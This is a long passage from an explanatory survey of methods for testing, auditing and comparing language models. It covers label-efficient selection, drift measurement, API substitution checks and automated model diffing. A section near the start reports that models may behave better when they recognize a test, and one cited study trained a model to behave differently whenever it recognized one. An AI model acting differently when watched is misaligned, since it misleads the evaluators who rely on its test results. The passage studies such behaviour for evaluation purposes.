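Keeping the test items secret is another defense against contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside experts can contribute their own data sets and see how leading models compare on them. The first tests cover models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns that good results on these tests may not carry over to other uses, so secrecy guards against contamination but doesn't show how a model would do on a different mix of items.

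### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may follow rules more carefully than it does in ordinary work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, 0.8%. Its rate in ordinary work could be higher, but nobody has shown that it is.

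Language models don't always behave differently when they notice a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one study, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In another, researchers trained a model to act differently whenever it recognized a test. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added to its safety report that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

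If two models react to being tested in the same way, the difference between them may also hold in real use, but there is no guarantee that they react the same way. A company can reduce the problem by testing with real requests from its own logs, in their original format and with the usual tools attached. It can then check by hand whether failures are more common in a sample of live conversations than in the test.

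### Testing on one's own task with few labels

The most direct remedy for all three problems is to test the models on the company's own questions. Running them is usually cheap, and the main cost is having people judge which answers are right, which is called labeling. The simplest plan is to label a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of each model's accuracy and of the difference between the models.

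A company that only wants to know which of two models is better can skip most of that work. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the question doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose A and B answer 2,000 logged questions and differ on 400 (20%). People label a random sample of 100 of those 400 and find that only A is right on 50, only B on 30, and neither on 20. A leads by 20 percentage points on the sample, and by an estimated 0.2 × 20 = 4 points across all 2,000 questions.

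| Labeling plan | Labels | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all questions | 100 | 4.0 points |
| Random sample of questions where the answers differ | 100 | 1.7 points |
| Random sample of all questions | 520 | 1.7 points |

If the company labels only the questions on which the models disagree, it learns nothing about mistakes that both models make. It should also label some questions on which they agree, to find out whether the better model is good enough. With free-text answers, someone also has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

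Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend the idea to many candidates. Their method, Select-LLM, starts by giving each model *j* an equal probability $P_j$ of being the best. It then picks the question *q* that minimizes

$$\sum_j \sum_k P_j P_k\, s_{jk}(q)$$

where $s_{jk}(q)$ measures how similar the answers of models *j* and *k* are. The chosen question is therefore one on which the likeliest winners disagree most. After a person supplies the right answer, the method raises the probability of models whose answers came close to it, lowers the others and picks again.

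The group tested Select-LLM on 23 data sets, with stored answers from 156 models. On every data set, Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest of five other methods to identify the best model every time. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian–English translation to 81.8% on one test of news summaries.

Those figures apply once there are enough labels to be sure which model is best. With fewer labels, the method can do worse than random sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, when Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of trials, its choice in the worst 5% of trials scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.4% for random sampling. When it found the best model in 80% of trials, its figure fell to 2.2%. Someone who can get only a few labels may therefore be safer with a random sample.

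*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to find the best model with over 70% fewer labels than the previous best method needed. It was tested on classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories, and not on language models.

The reduction in labels is smaller when the aim is to measure one model's score. According to sampling theory, testers should divide the items into groups and label more items from groups that are large or have mixed results. If group *k* has $N_k$ items and its results have standard deviation $\sigma_k$, its share of the labels should be proportional to $N_k\sigma_k$. Since $\sigma_k$ is unknown before labeling, testers estimate it with another model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that this method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling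 for the same error.

### When to stop labeling

Durmazkeser and colleagues could measure how many labels they saved because they already had every label and knew which model was best. A company doesn't have this information, and Durmazkeser and colleagues leave the question of when to stop labeling to future work.

Checking for significance after every batch and stopping at the first positive result makes a false positive more likely. If two models are equally good, testing at the 5% level produces a false winner about 14% of the time with five equally spaced checks and about 25% of the time with twenty.

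A betting score avoids this. It starts at 1 and changes each time a label shows that only one model was right. If A has won *a* of these contests so far and B has won *b*, the score is multiplied by

$$\frac{2(a+1)}{a+b+2} \text{ if A wins the next one,} \qquad \frac{2(b+1)}{a+b+2} \text{ if B does.}$$

If the models are equally good, the two factors average exactly 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. The company can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20.

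Being able to check the results at any time requires stronger evidence. The 60-to-40 split in the earlier 500-item example was borderline significant in a fixed-size test, but its betting score is only 0.9. A 60-to-30 split scores 20.2, which is enough to stop. If the ratio stays at 60 to 40, the score reaches 20 after about 280 contests.

The guarantee holds only if people label the disagreements in random order. If a program such as Select-LLM chooses them, it may begin with a subject that suits one model. When two models are almost equal, the score may never reach 20, so the company should set a maximum number of labels and decide beforehand how small a difference it would ignore.

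### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Another approach is to predict which new items a model will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales that describe what an item demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or spotting relevant information. Levels run from 0 to "5 or more". They used a language model to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and tested 15 models on the items.

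A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands helps predict whether the model will succeed and explain why. For example, a model with a logical ability of 2 will probably fail an item that demands 4, and its logic is the likely cause. Unlike an average score, an ability estimate shouldn't change much when someone adds easy items to the test.

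For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model. It takes the item's 18 ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success. They compared it with a language model trained to make the same prediction directly from the question. AUROC is again the chance that a success gets a higher probability than a failure, and the averages below give more weight to the more accurate models:

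| Where the new items come from | AUROC, rated demands | Calibration error, rated demands | AUROC, trained language model | Calibration error, trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

A company's own questions are most like the last row. Rated demands still work better there than the alternative, but they lose accuracy, especially for models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to having too few very hard items. Current models are much stronger than o1, so harder items matter even more now.

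These predictions can help a company decide which questions to send to a person, but they are too rough for choosing between two models with similar scores. With a calibration error of 0.04, a model's predicted average score can be off by up to 4 points. The predicted gap between two such models could then be off by up to 8 points, which is more than the gap most buyers want to detect.

### Is the interface still serving the same model?

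All these results describe the model the company tested. Most companies use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider over the internet. The provider may offer a fixed version under a dated name, but it can still change the software, the hardware or the model behind that name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers do this to increase speed or to block a newly discovered attack.

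*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from the published model. The provider may have swapped in a cheaper model or stored the right one at lower numerical precision. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes such swaps from drift, where the provider considers the model unchanged but its configuration no longer matches the one evaluated.

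For a model with public weights, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with those from the API. In one method, the auditor draws, say, 99 answers to a prompt from the trusted copy, adds the API's answer and ranks all 100 by the probability the copy assigns them. If both are the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the API's answers cluster at one end of the ranking over many prompts, the models differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model, so audit prompts should look like normal traffic.

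A cheaper check is to request a single token, such as a "random" number. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the numbers they give most often differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* uses the distribution of these answers as a fingerprint, which works even if the API returns only text. Other methods track the probabilities a model assigns to each possible token. These methods are sensitive to small changes, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that only 23% of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned the probabilities.

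An audit also has to tolerate harmless differences, because honest providers run the same model on different machines and software. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for these differences. On two model families, it kept false alarms within its limit for all 26 honest services. With a few hundred requests, which cost cents, it could detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers. An earlier study by Cai and colleagues had concluded that software alone can't reliably detect subtle substitutions, so this is progress, at least for models with public weights.

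A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy of it to compare with later versions. The best substitute is to save many of the model's answers on the day of the evaluation and compare later answers with them. This can show that the model has changed, but not whether the change made it worse for the customer's task.

### Measuring drift in behavior

Kaplan's study, published in October 2026, measures changes in behavior directly. Kaplan checks the method the way laboratories check a scale, which should give the same reading for the same object twice and read 100 grams for a 100-gram weight. The study compares each model with itself, where the true difference is zero, and with versions that have had a known amount of harmful training.

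The main test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, that check whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needs. Another language model labels the answers, and drift is the change in the share labeled good. Kaplan used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, of which only Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering. To create drift, Kaplan trained each model further on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between none and all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones.

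The comparison of each model with itself worked as it should. Across 40 model versions and settings, the 95% interval for the difference between two rounds of answers excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. The smallest drift the test could detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama.

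The known doses produced a surprise. The table shows drift in percentage points, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

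At the 75% dose, a model that was 30 points worse with reasoning off would have passed a test with reasoning on. The model's reasoning looked about as good as its answers, so it wasn't hiding bad intentions there. Even 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the drift at that dose. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so they should test a model at the setting they will use, and again whenever they change it.

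When the test finds no change, Kaplan uses an equivalence test to bound how large a missed change could be. For the 75% version with reasoning on, the bound is 3 points in either direction. This is slightly too small because it leaves out variation between servers, which was up to 3 points for an unchanged model.

Grading errors by the labeling model caused only 2–16% of the variation in a comparison, far less than the judges' share in Messing's study of AILuminate. Adding questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better labeling model.

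The evidence comes from two small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, and updates by a large provider may cause different kinds of drift. But a model can change without harmful training data. After Llama was trained only on correct medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points. The same training lowered Qwen's rate by 31 points with reasoning off. A company that adapts a model to its own documents should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the documents are harmless.

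The company with the leave assistant can use the same design on a small scale. On the day it chooses model B, it asks a fixed set of questions twice and records how much the results vary. To test whether it can detect a known change, it can attach last year's policy to 10% of the questions and check that the test picks up the extra errors. After each update, it asks the questions again. If the lower end of the interval for B's lead over A was 4 points and the update lowered B's score by at most 3 points, B is still ahead, as long as A hasn't changed.

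## How can the differences between two models be found and described in words?

The tests so far produce numbers, such as an error rate or the size of A's lead over B. A personnel office choosing between two assistants may also want to know what they do differently, which a single number doesn't show. The simplest way to find out is to split the score by topic.

### Breakdowns by topic

*LLMMaps* (Puchert, Poonam and colleagues, 2023) draws the topics of a test as a branching map. For each topic, a bar shows the model's accuracy and a scatter of dots shows the number of questions. One map shows how an early version of ChatGPT did on 997 biomedical questions. The model's accuracy ranged from 59% to 78% across broad fields, but across narrower topics it ranged from 0% on one in medical ethics to 100% on innate immunity.

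Narrow topics easily produce such extremes because they have few questions. A model that is right 70% of the time will answer three out of three questions correctly 34% of the time. Puchert and colleagues urge caution about astronomy in a science test, where the dots were sparse. They put more weight on physics in the same test, where GPT-3 did better than its successor ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had the best overall score.

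Comparing two models topic by topic is noisier than it looks. In the earlier 500-item example, A leads B by 4 points. If the items cover 20 topics with 25 questions each, the standard error of A's lead in one topic is √(0.198/25), or 8.9 points. Even if A's true lead were 4 points in every topic, we would expect its measured results to lead B's by about 21 points in its best topic and trail by about 13 in its worst. Someone could easily write a convincing paragraph about A's strength in parental leave and weakness in sick pay based only on noise.

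Showing that A's lead is larger in one topic than in another takes even more data. The difference between two leads has a standard error of 12.6 points, so A's leads in two topics chosen in advance would have to differ by about 25 points to support the claim.

Holm's correction works for topics as well as for pairs of models. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

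$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The analyst then reports the *k* smallest p-values. Under conditions that many audits roughly meet, this keeps the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding, at or below *q*. Chandrahas's library can apply either correction to every pair of models on every subset at once, so the analyst doesn't correct only for the subsets that looked interesting.

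Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied how well an audit can find patterns in a single model's errors. Their procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the answer needs several lookups. On half of the data, it compares the error rate with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the questions to create "decoy" properties, which can be related to errors only by chance. If *R* of *L* real properties and *D* of *K* decoys exceed a threshold, the estimated share of false patterns is

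$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(1, R)}$$

With 6 of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys above the threshold, the estimate is about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It reports a pattern only if the other half of the data shows a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

On 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to long chains of lookups. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the other questions. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no patterns, but this is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with the same sample sizes (115 to 160 questions), JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

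The decoys were also unnecessary. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same check on the second half found the same six patterns. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, this method produced a false pattern in at most 1.6% of trials, compared with up to 8.5% for JANUS.

Another remedy is to pull noisy topics toward the rest of the test. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate a model's accuracy on a topic by blending its average there with a prediction from the other topics. On several data sets, the blend was more precise than either ingredient. In a simple version for A's lead, the topic's own figure gets the weight

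$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where *τ* is how much the true leads typically vary between topics. If *τ* is 3 points, the weight is 9/(9 + 79), or about 0.10, and the impressive 21-point lead shrinks to 4 + 0.10 × 17, or 5.7 points.

### From paired answers to a tested sentence

A breakdown can only show differences on topics that somebody thought to list. Model diffing is an automatic search for systematic differences between two models, including ones nobody expected. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used this version:

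1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, another language model lists the differences between the two answers, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same theme. It then groups remarks with similar meanings.
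4. A language model summarizes each group in one testable sentence, the hypothesis. The hypothesis names the model that most of the remarks pointed to, and the program drops any group in which that majority is below 65%.
5. An LLM judge receives both models' answers to 500 new prompts and decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or whether neither does. It isn't told which model the hypothesis names, and the order of the answers is random.

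The test on held-out data in step 5 is essential. Steps 2 to 4 would probably produce some hypotheses even for two copies of the same model, because a few small groups of remarks will lean 65% to one side by chance. Such a hypothesis would identify the right copy only about half the time on new answers.

### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A "vibe" is a scale on which two answers can differ, for example from formal to friendly. GPT-4o proposed the scales after reading small batches of paired answers. Two cheaper models then judged every pair, giving 1 if model A's answer was higher on the scale, −1 if it was lower and 0 for a tie. Each judge saw each pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

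A useful vibe has to meet three criteria. The judges must agree on it, which the system measures with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. The system drops any vibe with a kappa below 0.2.

A vibe must also separate the models. The separation score is the average of the judges' scores over all pairs. If model A is friendlier in 300 of 500 pairs and less friendly in 100, the score is 0.4. The system drops vibes that score less than 0.05. Finally, the vibes should help predict which answer people prefer. After each round, the system searches for new vibes in the pairs where it misidentified the models.

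Dunlap and colleagues applied this to Chatbot Arena contests between Llama-3-70b and two stronger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics. Using only the vibes, a simple statistical model identified which model had written which answer 80% of the time and predicted the human vote 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance for each. A ready-made list of ten common traits did worse at identifying the models (72%) but about as well at predicting votes (61%), so the automatic search did little more to explain why people preferred Llama.

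The same study compared VibeCheck's findings with those of human observers. Earlier researchers had asked 200 people to compare answers from ChatGPT with answers written by humans, which produced a list of ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them but missed the one that matters most for trustworthiness, that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, which proposed the vibes, missed it because it has the same weakness. Repeated runs of VibeCheck can also find different vibes.

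### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, check every answer against the same long list of concepts. Having a language model compare every pair of answers instead is expensive, and the results depend on which differences it happens to detect.

When a language model processes a text, it represents each token internally as a list of numbers **x**. Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that converts **x** into a much longer list **a**, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original:

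$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

where *σ* is a simple function that helps keep most entries at zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and **b** so that the reconstruction is close to **x**. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries features. A language model names each one by comparing passages that activate it with passages that don't.

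The two models being compared can be closed, because the sparse autoencoder (SAE) belongs to a separate "reader" model that only processes their answers. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an SAE of 65,536 features. For each feature, they count how many of each model's answers activate it, then look for the largest differences between the two models. A language model turns these differences into hypotheses, which a judge then checks.

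In a comparison with nine other leading models on 1,000 prompts, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton, but its question was how many had left the basket. Grok-4 replied that the riddle had never mentioned a basket. Methods that relied on language models alone cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

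An SAE can only find concepts that it has learned and that somebody has labeled. About 4,000 of this SAE's features have no label. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, the company that built it, removed many of the features related to harm. Such a gap would matter little in a study of tone, but it could hide the differences that a safety audit is meant to find.

### Which model predicts a text better

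*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also compares two models, but on a large collection of text that neither wrote, and looks for the kinds of words that one model predicts better than the other. It represents each word by 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, together with the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features then finds groups of words that have similar contexts and similar gaps between the two probabilities. The researchers keep a group only if the typical gap is more than 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names the groups, and the researchers correct or discard poor names.

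On about 80 million words, the smaller versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (the measure of predictive error from the first section), at 9.86 and 9.80. Yet comparisons between these two families produced more distinct groups than any others. Llama predicted quotation marks and tabs better, while OLMo predicted semicolons and certain web code better. Overall scores can also be misleading. The chat version of the smaller Llama had a much worse perplexity than the version it was trained from, but it was better in 17 of the 26 groups that separated them, including conversational phrases.

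Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether these gaps appear in text that the models write. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and predicted which of the larger models would use each more often. Six of the predictions were confirmed at the 5% significance level. The method needs each model's probability for every word, which few closed services provide. The skill it measures also has little to do with reliability, since a model that predicts semicolons well may still answer questions about leave policy incorrectly.

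### The two main approaches compared

Kempf and colleagues ran the language-model method and the SAE method on the same answers. They changed the SAE method so that the reader model also received the prompt, because the answer "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

They scored each hypothesis *h* on the 500 held-out prompts. The judge's verdict $J_i$ on prompt *i* is 1 if the behavior appears more strongly in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it appears more strongly in the other model, and 0 if it is absent or equally strong in both. With *n* prompts,

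$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{i: J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{i: J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i: J_i \neq 0\}}$$

Earlier work gave each hypothesis a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

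The distinction mattered when the group compared a small Qwen model with a version that had extra training on risky financial advice. These were two of the findings from the language-model method:

| The retrained model... | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

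A list sorted by the combined score would put the harmful advice far below the length of the answers, although the harmful advice is the main thing a buyer needs to know about. The 100% accuracy is also uncertain, because a frequency of 3.4% means only 17 of the 500 prompts. With 17 correct verdicts out of 17, the 95% lower bound on the accuracy is about 84%.

Both methods found the harmful advice, and their average frequency and accuracy were similar. The language-model method described behavior in more general terms. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, that method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

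Neither method found the most subtle difference. A version of Google's Gemma had been trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both methods reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and more repetition. The model did make this assumption when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to reveal it. Even on those, the original and retrained models each assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, and the difference between them was not significant.

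The judge made the problem worse by classifying one packing list with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another with the same phrase as neutral. A set of prompts about clothes, health and travel might still have revealed the assumption. So a company should run these methods on its own staff's questions, because general conversation may contain almost nothing about leave.

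### Side effects of a change to a model

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing a model with a changed version of itself, which adds a statistical test to the pipeline. The method groups prompts on similar subjects and splits each group in two, keeping all answers to the same prompt together. A language model then writes a single hypothesis for each group from about 20 paired answers on one side of the split.

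A second language model receives the hypothesis and one answer at a time, without being told which version wrote the answer. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the original model rather than the changed one. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rank order of two sets of scores, checks whether the original's answers tend to score higher. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with *q* at 5%, then corrects for the number of hypotheses. The whole process costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

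To check that the method finds real differences, the group gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the pipeline four times for each persona. At least one hypothesis described the right persona in every run, although the pipeline used only prompts about other personas. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a correct description.

They then examined three real changes. Distillation trained a small Llama model on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing altered ten facts directly in a model's weights. Unlearning was meant to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the test, averaged over three runs. AUC here is the chance that the original model's answer scores higher than the changed model's.

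| Change | Personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Text about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.58–0.59 |

The zero for unlearning is reassuring, because a method that always finds a difference would be useless for an audit. The ten hypotheses in the same row show that side effects can be confined to one kind of prompt. After unlearning, the model more often left sentences about people unfinished or got people's roles wrong.

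Knowledge editing had the strangest effects. The edited model tended to drift into discussing politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and one of the edited facts involved the capital of Albania. According to the summary of the findings, the edited model was also more willing to justify harm. A standard test that measures only the model's probability of answering "Yes" or "No" had shown almost no change.

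A hypothesis can pass this test without being entirely true. Many hypotheses combine several claims, for example that the original model tells stories, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses harmful statements. If the stories alone are enough to tell the models apart, the hypothesis passes even if the claim about harm is wrong. The summaries of recurring themes, which are easier to read, have not been statistically tested. A company should therefore test any of these claims separately before acting on it. The method may also miss rare failures because it examines typical answers.

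### Can a reader predict the other model's answers?

A stricter check is whether the description helps someone predict what a model will do. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave a language model a sample of cases with two models' outputs and asked it to describe how the models differ. A second language model then received the description, new cases and one compared model's outputs on them, and had to predict the other's outputs. They also ran the test in the other direction and averaged the results.

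They compared small classifiers, not language models. The classifiers were logistic regressions, decision trees and simple neural networks trained on tables of data about blood donors, diabetes and cars. The two models in each pair differed by at most 5 points in accuracy but gave different outputs in 15% to 30% of cases.

For decision trees that disagreed in 20% to 25% of cases, the reader's predictions were right up to 80% of the time. But a reader who ignored the description and copied the first model's outputs would be right whenever the models agree, which is 75% to 80% of the time. Doda and colleagues therefore also report accuracy separately for cases where the models agree and cases where they differ. The table uses their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the blood donor data, which has two categories. The last column assumes that the models disagree in 22.5% of cases.

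| How the reader predicts | Right where the models differ | Right where they agree | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the other model | 0% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Always picks the opposite | 100% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Uses the description | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| Uses a description based on the trees' rules as well | 75% | 94% | 90% |

Copying and always picking the opposite both average 50% across the middle two columns, while the description averages 76.5%, so it gives the reader some information about where the models disagree. Descriptions improved most when the model writing them also had the rules inside the decision trees. The gains were small for logistic regressions and neural networks, so providing the billions of weights in a language model would probably not help much either.

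The company could test a description of its leave assistants in the same way. Suppose the description is that B refers questions about parental leave to the personnel office, while A answers them. A colleague reads it, then gets 100 new questions with A's answers and marks the ones they expect B to refer. If the colleague does no better than someone who hasn't read the description, the company has no reason to rely on it.

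### Causes, style and trustworthiness

Even an accurate description of how the answers differ doesn't explain why they differ. Pope and colleagues could connect the Albanian politics to an edited fact because they had made the edits. A customer who notices a new behavior in a closed model after an update usually doesn't know what was changed.

Methods that use the models' internal activity get closer to the cause of a difference. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one autoencoder on the internal activity of two different models, with separate sets of features for what the models share and for what only one of them has. Strengthening or weakening a feature in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B while it was writing switched its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text on and off. This is much better evidence of a mechanism than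 a pattern in the answers, but it doesn't show what in the training produced the feature. The method also requires access to both models' weights. On artificial data, it found more of the true differences than earlier designs but usually reported more false ones too.

A buyer usually cares more about whether a difference affects trustworthiness than about what caused it. In another VibeCheck experiment, Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Llama-405b only on math problems that both had solved correctly. An LLM judge still preferred GPT-4o's answer in 76% of cases. Llama used more headings and explained its steps at greater length. Using the vibes, the researchers could tell which model wrote an answer 97% of the time and predict which answer was preferred 73% of the time.

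A description is therefore most useful for deciding what to measure next. For example, if B is described as giving exact numbers of carry-over days more often than A, the company can collect a few hundred questions about carry-over, check both models' numbers against the policy, and compare the error rates with a paired test.

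## Do people choose better models when they are shown comparisons?

A correct comparison may not help people choose the better model. To test whether it does, researchers need to know which model is better for a task, show people the comparison and count how many pick that model. Most experiments of this kind used simple classifiers or simulated systems. Studies of people choosing between language models mostly record how they decided, without checking whether they chose the better one.

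### Choosing between classifiers

An early experiment from 2016 tested explanations made with LIME, a method that can show why a program put a text in a certain category. LIME makes many altered versions of the text, records how the program's output changes and lists the words that affect the output most.

The developers of LIME trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The original classifier relied partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Before training the second classifier, the developers removed many of these words. It did worse on messages from the same collection but better on new web pages about the two subjects:

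| Classifier | Accuracy on the same collection | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The usual test score favored the worse of the two classifiers. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with up to six words for each of six documents. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method, and the documents were either chosen at random or selected to cover the most influential words. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. The share who picked the better classifier, which would have been 50% by guessing, ranged from 68% with the simpler method and random documents to 89% with LIME and the selected documents.

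This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a flaw that a test score doesn't show, but the flaw was unusually easy to see. The classifiers classified each text only by which words it contained, so a short list of words explained most of what they did, and people need no training to see that "Posting" is a bad reason to call a text atheist. A language model's answer about carry-over days depends on the whole question, the attached policy and the words the model has already written. The answer may be wrong even if it is based on the right paragraph. The experiment also used only one pair of classifiers, and no group saw the documents without explanations.

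In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people choose better if they can ask questions about an explanation. Sixty people, none of them AI experts, had to find the most accurate of three image classifiers, whose true accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. All three agreed on every picture shown, so participants could only go by the explanations, which marked the parts of the picture that had influenced each classifier.

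After a first round of choices, a third of the participants discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot that the group had trained for this purpose. Another third talked to LLaVa-1.5, the general model from which the group had built EMCEE. The rest spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations. Everyone then chose again. Averaged over the four explanation methods in the study, the results were:

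| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% | 47% |
| LLaVa-1.5 | 46% | 54% |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% |

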